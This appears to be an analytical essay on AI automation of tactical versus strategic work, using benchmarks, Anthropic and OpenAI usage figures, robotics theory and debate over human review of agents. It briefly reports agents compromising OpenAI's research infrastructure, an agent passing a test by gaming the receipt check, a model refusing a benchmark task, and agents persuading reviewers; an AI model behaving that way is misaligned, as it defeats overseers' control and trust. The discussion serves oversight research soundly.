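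Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. The task was hard, but Claude could easily check each guess, because a job either crashed or kept running.

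An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. If the test for double charging checks only the receipt, the agent can pass by leaving the second charge off the receipt.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A software project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the shared code. They consider more than test results because they will have to maintain the code for years. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, uses only automated tests to score changes. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests. They could reject a change because it failed at its main purpose, broke something else or was poorly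 written.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its changes. Without this adjustment, disagreements among the maintainers would lower the models' scores.

In June 2026, when models had nearly reached the maximum score on SWE-bench, the coding company Cognition introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark built around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code is now the minimum and that the harder question is whether models write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives a project's code and a single issue to fix. The benchmark grades the result with tests the agent hasn't seen and a checklist written by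 maintainers, which covers whether the change works, breaks anything, and follows the project's style and conventions.

FrontierCode is still a test of tactical decisions, because someone has already chosen the issue and the maintainers have put their preferences into the checklist. Maintainers also reject well-written features because they don't want the project to grow in that direction. Grading a fix to a given issue does not test that kind of strategic decision.

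### How long agents run and who decides

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their staff and customers use agents. The table combines figures from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A turn lasts from when an agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measurement | Earlier figure | Later figure |
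|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
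| Agent working time per unit of human working time, OpenAI research | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (August 2026) |

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, much less than those in the first row. Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

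An agent can run for a long time without controlling the goal. If it works for a day on one request, it makes thousands of tactical decisions and may make no strategic ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer than run length to measuring the level of control. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

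Anthropic's division between planning and execution resembles the one between strategy and tactics, but it counts choosing an approach, which is a tactical decision, as planning, along with deciding what to do and what counts as finished. The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made may therefore include few decisions about goals. The sample also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, a substantial share of use in which people presumably make fewer decisions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups where software continuously feeds agents tasks from a list and people step in only when something fails.

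Agents still need help with longer tasks. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People interrupted Claude Code most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and in 35% of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches.

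### Reviewing AI-written code

If engineers merge eight times as much code, someone who spent five hours a week on review in 2024 now needs 40 hours to give every line the same attention. Anthropic has found that human review has become a bottleneck, which it explains with Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

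If an engineer spends 75% of their time writing code and 25% reviewing it, making the writing 10 times as fast would about triple their output. Even if writing took no time, output could only quadruple unless review also became faster or less thorough.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a useful gain because the existing checks had missed those bugs. But Anthropic's engineers had written that code, and a model may be worse at finding faults in code it wrote itself, since it can repeat the misunderstanding that caused them. Project Vend had a similar problem because its AI chief executive shared the AI shopkeeper's weaknesses.

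It is harder to tell how well people review. Anthropic's staff correct Claude less and less, and its success rate on their most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as successful if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. This rate would rise if Claude wrote better code, but also if users paid less attention and left faults uncorrected. Inattention is a real possibility because of the out-of-the-loop problem.

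Data from Claude Code suggest that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching more selectively, or they may be attempting harder tasks that go wrong more often.

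Approving an agent's every step gives limited protection. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer says Claude Code often asked permission for commands he didn't understand, and he soon gave blanket approval for many of them. He recommends running the agent in a sandbox with access only to what it needs, and reviewing the finished work. Software companies already test changes, have an experienced developer read them, and release them to a small share of users first. These checks suit agents because they apply to the result, however many steps produced it. But sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

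None of these figures measures how many faults human reviewers miss, or whether they miss more as the volume of changes grows. A company could find out by planting known faults in a few changes, as airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Before release, it would remove any planted faults the reviewers had missed.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

AI research involves a lot of coding, but it also requires people to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Its benchmark supplies the problem and measures how well a model designs and interprets experiments.

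TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and this continues for up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or 120 hours in total. This split prevents a model from scoring well just because it programs well.

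Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but they published one they had decided not to use. The researcher must select 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion, gathered from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well it predicts good-quality text, averaged over the languages. The pool has about 120 times as much Chinese as Zulu, but both count equally in the score. A sensible first experiment gives each language the same share and repeats the Zulu text to fill its quota. Later experiments might filter out menus, cookie notices and spam.

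Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Only the best human attempt at each task counts, so the standard for the models is higher than a typical expert's work.

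The main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = computing time the expert needs to reach score s / computing time the model needs to reach score s

Here s is the final score of whichever run ended lower. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, M is 2. Each model attempts each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers geometrically, so being four times as efficient on one task cancels being a quarter as efficient on another. This direct comparison doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's score, so they compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result.

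Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of 20 models with a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its multiplier is based on the other seven. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the newest models get to a good result much faster than their predecessors. The best models' final scores have doubled relative to the expert's only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

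The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used known methods or combined them, some changed a known method, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result may reflect the tasks and the 40-hour limit as much as the models.

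TasteVal tests the tactical level, because the model chooses the experiments but Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem and the score. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes this kind of taste as "choosing how to climb the mountain", which doesn't specify who chooses the problem.

In a variation of the test that comes a little closer to the strategic level, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four tasks, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these falls could be due to chance, and the experts the models were compared with had seen their own scores. If the effect is real, about half of the models' efficiency depends on someone else defining success.

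### Choosing research questions

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. A model reads two proposals and picks the better one, and the right answers come from researchers' own preferences. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their ratings and Anthropic kept only those they felt confident about, Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

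The best model, Claude Fable 5, gave the same answer as the researchers in 60% of cases, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with only 92 pairs of proposals. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what researchers like. A model that recognised a good idea the researchers had overlooked would score lower for it. Other benchmarks match a model's ideas to papers that later became influential, according to Jaffe and Sherburn, but those papers answer questions that people had already chosen to pursue.

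Anthropic also tested whether models could choose a better next step than a researcher partway through a project. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. In these cases, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

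In an Anthropic experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

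People at OpenAI and Anthropic still set the direction. OpenAI reports that its staff set research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. That small share is weak evidence that people make the decisions, since an agent could cancel a project in one sentence but would need thousands of lines to build it. It is also unclear whether people keep these decisions because the models are bad at them or because people don't want to give them up. Anthropic gives the first reason, writing that Claude still has large gaps in judgement about which goals to choose. The company also credits Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI R&D work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), but an agent can lead a project whose goal a person has set.

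The most independent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Globaia's summary, the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

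## Why some tasks were automated early and others late

Automation has worked upward from the mechanical level in some fields but not in others. Compilers came about 70 years before coding agents, and people at AI companies still set the research priorities. Aircraft had autopilots long before they had collision avoidance. But navigation software was choosing routes for drivers years before cars could steer themselves, and when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, an IBM engineer had to move the pieces for it.

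### Saridis's principle

A theory from robotics seems to support the bottom-up view. *Analytical design of intelligent machines* (Saridis and Valavanis, 1988) orders the levels of a machine by the principle of "increasing precision with decreasing intelligence". Saridis's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later used this principle to design a two-armed robot for building structures in space, which he describes in *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*.

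The robot has three levels of control. The organisation level turns a person's command into a sequence of abstract actions, using very little information about the surroundings. The coordination level passes parts of that plan to separate coordinators for vision, motion and grasping. The execution level contains the cameras, the motors and their feedback loops. Each level has less to decide than the one above it and must be more precise.

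Saridis argues that knowledge must flow through the machine at a constant rate. The less data a level handles, the more it must reason about that data to sustain the flow. The organisation level works with a short list of possible actions, so it needs the most intelligence. The execution level applies simple rules to a large stream of measurements. He notes that most human organisations have a similar structure.

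To compare such different kinds of work, Saridis uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option. If the organisation level has eight equally likely plans, the entropy is 3 bits. If experience raises the probability of one plan to 93% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.56 bits. The machine chooses the sequence of actions with the least entropy, then updates the probabilities according to how well the plan worked.

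At the execution level, Saridis gives each possible control action u a probability that falls as its cost V(u) rises:

p(u) = e^(−λ − μ·V(u))

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and μ sets how strongly the cost V(u) affects them. With μ = 1, an arm movement with a cost of 1 is about 7.4 times as probable as one with a cost of 3. Taking logarithms gives −ln p(u) = λ + μ·V(u), so the lowest-cost action is also the least uncertain. The same measure applies to the cameras, where halving the typical error in a distance measurement removes one bit of uncertainty. Saridis can therefore express planning, seeing and moving in the same unit.

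None of this shows which level is easiest to build. The formula converts costs into different units, but an engineer still has to supply them. Saridis wanted to automate all three levels and offered the principle as a way to design machines, so it predicts the order of automation only if intelligence, in his sense, is the hardest thing for engineers to provide. It also does not apply to strategic control, because a person gives the robot its command.

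### Moravec's observation

Saridis put vision and motion at the bottom of his hierarchy, where a machine needs the least intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought these were the hardest to automate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but could not see and move about as well as a one-year-old. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a robot he had programmed, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

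Moravec argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people perceive and move without effort and underestimate how complicated both are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

Balance is an ancient skill too, but autopilots automated it early because their problem is easier. A feedback loop acts on a measurement, and a gyroscope measures the aircraft's angle directly. To pick up a cup, a robot has to work out the cup's position from millions of pixels, decide where to grip it, and then move its arm, and only moving the arm resembles what an autopilot does.

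Machines reason far better than they did in 1988. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and verified progress with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The paper's test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

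The questions come in groups of four close variants. For each group, at least three out of four people had to solve the original version, and at least one AI model had to get it wrong. Kelly and colleagues then gave every question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

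Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions include a picture, but the figures imply that models gave wrong answers at least 1.9 times as often on questions with pictures as on questions without. More time to reason made little difference on visual questions. With less reasoning, the model Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistently correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

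People had the opposite pattern, answering 76% of mathematical questions and 84% of visual ones correctly, while the models averaged 98% and 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People answered a larger set of questions than the models did, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but that order is what Moravec would have expected.

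But the difference is shrinking. GPT-6.2 Astra gave consistently correct answers to 90% of the groups of visual questions, compared with 74% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Models have more room to improve on other tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models answered 65.6% correctly within three tries.

These tests cover seeing but not moving. Warehouse robots can now handle many ordinary objects. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. Homes are harder because they vary more. In the same year, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens it had never been in, though it often made mistakes, and 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that relied on a remote human operator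 for chores it had not learned. The field moves quickly, so these examples may be out of date.

If a remote operator looking through a household robot's cameras can load a dishwasher with its arms, the motors and their feedback loops are good enough. The robot lacks the ability to recognise what is in front of it and choose how to handle it. Household robots are therefore weak evidence against the claim that mechanical control was automated early, but they show that some tactical decisions any child can make are harder to automate than chess.

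### Six other explanations

Software can improve quickly at a task if it can check its own results. In mathematics, for example, the proof-checking program Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof. But this explanation fits business badly. All 15 of the real businesses that AI models ran for Andon Labs lost money, even though a bank balance is a very clear measure of results.

The speed of feedback explains the businesses better. A shopkeeper may wait months to find out whether an advertising campaign was worthwhile, whereas AlphaZero played all its chess training games in about nine hours. But a hurricane forecaster also waits days for each result, and AI has become very good at forecasting hurricanes because its developers avoided the wait by training it on decades of past weather.

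Waymo's cars and Garmin's Autoland both depend on a bounded operating domain, which excludes many of the rare situations that cause failures. Language models are a clear exception, since people ask them about almost anything, and coding agents do well on software that the agents' developers have never seen.

Training data may explain why language models improved so much faster than household robots. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written, but there was no existing record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Robot developers have to collect such examples themselves, often by having people operate robots remotely, and Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of them from mobile robots. Autopilots don't fit this explanation, because engineers could write down the equations of flight and needed no examples. The visual errors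 in *Humanity's First Exam* don't fit very well either, because photographs are plentiful, though few come with an exact count of the keys on a ring.

Organisations may also hold back from automating a task when a machine's mistakes could do serious harm, though that harm matters mainly in comparison with the harm a person's mistakes would do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the risk of harm slows the adoption of AI. They discuss software from the medical-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at one hospital system found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. Mistakes by flight computers and airbags can also kill, but engineers automated those jobs decades ago because people are too slow to do them.

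Some decisions stay with people because someone has to answer for them. A mayor who orders an evacuation has to defend the order to voters. At OpenAI, agents carry out well-defined research tasks, but people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Responsibility can move from a person to a company, however. Traffic law used to hold a driver responsible for each turn and lane change, but Waymo now answers to regulators for millions that its cars make without a driver.

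### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think ease of verification is becoming a more important explanation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. A gap is to be expected because, in training, software can check and reward millions of attempts at coding or mathematics, but not a choice of research direction, which may take years to judge.

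All three also took part in the experiment they cite as evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model Claude Opus 4.8, and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

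The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose research directions much like the original authors', but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

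The experiment included only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models have come out since. Most importantly, the experiment measured performance at only one time, so although it is evidence of a gap, it doesn't show that the gap is growing.

METR's latest results show that models still do poorly on some open-ended tasks but are improving quickly on one of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical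 arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar".

The best attempt to measure growth in the gap is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026). It compares METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, on benchmarks and on work that OpenAI staff actually assign, using figures from OpenAI. For an 80% chance of success, the same models' horizon was 33 times as long on benchmarks as on assigned work. Naam also finds that the horizon on assigned work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend. However, he estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible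 for anyone.

Whether a gap is growing also depends on whether one measures it as a difference or as a ratio. If one horizon rises from 2 hours to 4 while another rises from 10 minutes to 20, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that verifiability isn't the whole explanation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Developers can largely check inference code by testing its output and measuring its speed, so agents should have done better on the inference tasks if verifiability were all that mattered.

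Another piece of evidence against a widening gap is less direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from speeding up further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) If poor judgement by models were a serious obstacle, it might have appeared as a bottleneck. But Anthropic's researchers can still supply the judgement themselves, so this is weak evidence about what the models can do alone.

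A gap between checkable and open-ended work seems to exist, but nobody has shown that it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers, which would be a much better test of whether it is growing.

### Unwritten knowledge at a particle accelerator

*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory near Chicago. PID loops like those in cruise control keep many quantities at their targets, and scripts carry out routine sequences, but people decide what to do when the beam changes.

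These controllers work well within a range that experts have set. Conditions often drift outside it, and then an expert has to come to the control room, scan the beam, interpret the measurements and work out new settings. Miceli and colleagues place most of Fermilab's automation at Level 1 or below on an autonomy scale from 0 to 4. At Level 0, an operator changes a magnet's current by hand. Level 1 includes PID loops and scripts with fixed targets. Software that searches for better settings during a scan would be Level 2, but most of it is still in development.

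Retuning a beam is a tactical task, because the laboratory has already decided what the beam is for. The results are measurable, feedback is fast and the operating domain is a single machine, so by several of the explanations above, software should already do it. But Miceli and colleagues say that higher-level decisions still depend on what operators and experts know, and that the experts must formalise their practices before software can take over.

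Narayanan expects the same division of labour elsewhere, arguing that people can hand AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify, which leaves them with the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. This describes Fermilab well but is hard to test, because people often don't learn that a task can be specified until a machine does it. Before AlphaZero, a grandmaster's feel for a position would have seemed a good example of knowledge that nobody could write down.

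AlphaZero also shows that software can sometimes learn a task without experts writing down what they know. Software at Fermilab could try thousands of settings and learn from the results, but the laboratory's experiments need the beam, and bad settings would waste it. The software could learn from past records instead, but Fermilab built its systems to deliver beams, not to collect consistent data for AI. The equipment is also an obstacle, because about 30,000 of the devices can be reached only through electronics that the laboratory introduced over 50 years ago. Unwritten knowledge is therefore one of several reasons why people still do this work.

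### Comparing the explanations

The table below scores nine tasks on the six explanations. A "yes" means the explanation predicts that machines will have taken over most of the task. "Plentiful examples" includes examples that software can generate for itself, as AlphaZero did. The level-of-control explanation predicts that machines take over everything below the strategic level.

| Task | Level | Measurable result | Fast feedback | Bounded domain | Plentiful examples | Tolerable errors | Nobody has to answer for it | Have machines taken over? |
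|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an aircraft's attitude | Mechanical | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, even in aircraft that pilots can't stabilise |
| Playing chess | Tactical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, far better than people |
| Proving a given theorem | Tactical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including famous conjectures |
| Driving in a mapped city | Tactical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, with 82% fewer injury crashes |
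| Fixing a given software fault | Tactical | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly, with human review |
| Retuning an accelerator | Tactical | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No, experts do it |
| Household chores | Mechanical and tactical | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, robots needed human help in 2025 |
| Running a small business | Mainly tactical | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No, all 15 in one test lost money |
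| Choosing a research question | Strategic | No | No | No | No | No | No | No, people set priorities |
| **Correct predictions** | **6** | **6** | **7** | **7** | **8** | **5** | **6** | |

Whether examples were plentiful is the best predictor, correct in 8 of 9 cases. The level of control is correct in 6, one more than answering "yes" every time would give. Moravec's observation, treated as a rule that machines take over reasoning before perception and movement, is correct in 4. It is wrong about autopilots, driverless cars, accelerators, businesses and research questions.

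The differences are small, and many of the scores are debatable. If Fermilab's large archive of readings counts as plentiful examples, that explanation's score drops to 7, the same as for fast feedback and a bounded domain. The explanations also overlap, since fast feedback on a measurable result lets software generate its own examples. The table has only one strategic task, so it is a poor test of whether the strategic level is special.

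The best explanation fits every task except autopilots. All nine tasks fit a combined rule, that machines take over a task once engineers can either write it down as equations or give software plenty of examples with known results. This fit is weak evidence for the rule, because the rule comes from the same nine tasks. Household robots will be a fairer test. Companies are now collecting far more recordings of people and robots handling objects, so if the rule is right, robots should soon do most chores by themselves.

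## Whether people can keep strategic control while machines do the rest

If machines take over every task for which they have enough examples, people may eventually have little left to do except choose goals. People can formally keep that choice by refusing to delegate it. But competition may push them to delegate it anyway, and their choices may have little effect if machines do everything else.

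### Supervising agents like employees

In 2025 Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, argued that AI agents can do routine work while people make the strategic decisions. Organisations already have safeguards for delegating to employees, who may have aims of their own, and Lee thinks similar ones will work for agents.

One safeguard is to limit access, such as by giving an employee a key to one office and a login for certain files. Employers can't be too strict, because most people do several kinds of work in a week and their needs are hard to predict. Agents are easier to restrict, since a company can create a separate copy for each task, give it only what the task requires and delete it afterwards.

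Another safeguard is to divide important decisions into proposal, review and execution. Architects draw up plans before anyone builds a factory, and medical researchers submit a study to an ethics board before recruiting patients. Lee expects that agents will write many of the proposals and help people assess them, but that people will insist on proposals they can understand.

He thinks people would improve the result even if the agents were much more intelligent, because good decisions also depend on context and values. A chief executive who sees the blueprint for a factory may realise she forgot to mention an important goal. She may also have heard privately that a supplier sometimes ships defective parts.

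Some readers of Understanding AI replied that AI systems will pick up this kind of knowledge on the job. Lee answered that much of it keeps changing and that people share it only with those they know. Software can learn some values from people's choices, though it needs new choices whenever people change their minds. But even if Lee is right that people will always know something useful, this only shows that a good decision-maker would consult them. An AI system could ask the chief executive what she wants, as an architect asks a client, and then make the decision itself.

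One reader pointed out a different weakness in limited access. A sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. Agents at OpenAI compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, so the first worry is no longer hypothetical. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his argument is much more convincing for agents about as capable as the employees he compares them to.

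### Competition and the cost of review

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that careful organisations may lose out to careless ones. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than people, companies, governments and armies might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" to keep up with their rivals.

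Lee replies that most important plans take a long time to carry out, so review adds little to the total. If a proposal takes time p, its review takes r and its execution takes x, dropping the review makes the whole process faster by a factor of:

(p + r + x) / (p + x)

Lee imagines an agent that designs a factory in five minutes, followed by a review of up to a month. The other times in this table are invented.

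| Task | Proposal | Review | Execution | Speed-up without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that people build | 5 minutes | 30 days | 540 days | 1.06 times |
| Factory that robots build | 5 minutes | 30 days | 60 days | 1.5 times |
| Experiment in software | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 4 hours | 3 times |
| Intercepting a missile | 1 second | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.9 times |

Lee's reply works well when people build the factory. It is weaker if robots speed up construction, and it hardly applies to the kind of AI research TasteVal measures, where the experiments run on computers.

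He also points out that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work faster with less oversight, but choose not to because a serious mistake would cost them more. That choice depends on who pays for the mistake. Suppose review costs a company 2 million a year and removes a 1% annual chance of an accident that would do 500 million of damage. The expected saving is 5 million a year, so review is worthwhile. If the company would pay only a fifth of the damage, its expected saving is 1 million a year, and the company saves money by dropping the review.

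A rival that drops the review also has an 82% chance of going 20 years without such an accident. During that time it saves 2 million a year and appears better managed. Competition is therefore most likely to erode review where accidents are rare and mostly harm other people. Laws that make companies pay for the damage, or require the review, can remove much of this pressure.

Organisations may also drop review without meaning to. One reader argued that people defer to experts all the time and will defer to a system that their managers describe as superhuman. Lee replied that the legal profession had learned from lawyers who got into trouble for filing AI-written documents without checking them. But a strategic mistake is harder to detect than a made-up citation, which a judge can look up. A company may wait ten years to find out whether it entered the right market, and even then its directors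 may disagree.

The amount of work AI systems could do also makes strategic control difficult. A reader imagined AI systems slightly better than the best human experts that cost $0.01 an hour, while an expert costs about $100. At those prices, 10,000 hours of AI work cost as much as one hour of human review. People could afford to review only a tiny part of the work, so they would have to choose that part well. They could still keep strategic control if the important choices about goals were easy to find, but agents can make such choices while filling gaps in their instructions.

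### Decisions in combat

One of Lee's readers offered combat as a counterexample, arguing that nobody wants a bodyguard to wait for approval, especially if the attacker uses AI that doesn't wait. Lee agreed that combat is one of the harder cases and that armies will give machines some authority, with harmful results. But he expects that authority to be mostly tactical. A drone might decide when to fire at its assigned target, while generals still decide what kinds of target to attack and how many drones to send.

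Some of the decisions Lee leaves to the generals are strategic only in the military sense. Once a general has decided to hold a town, working out how many drones that requires is a tactical problem, and software may soon do it better than people. Deciding whether the town is worth the expected deaths is strategic. An army could therefore automate much more than Lee predicts without letting machines choose its goals.

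Machines that make only tactical decisions can still have strategic effects. If a drone fires on a foreign patrol by mistake, the government that sent it may face a war it did not choose. In 1999 the American general Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for a junior soldier whose actions can affect the outcome of a whole operation. An army can discipline and retrain a corporal who makes a mistake, but thousands of drones with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day.

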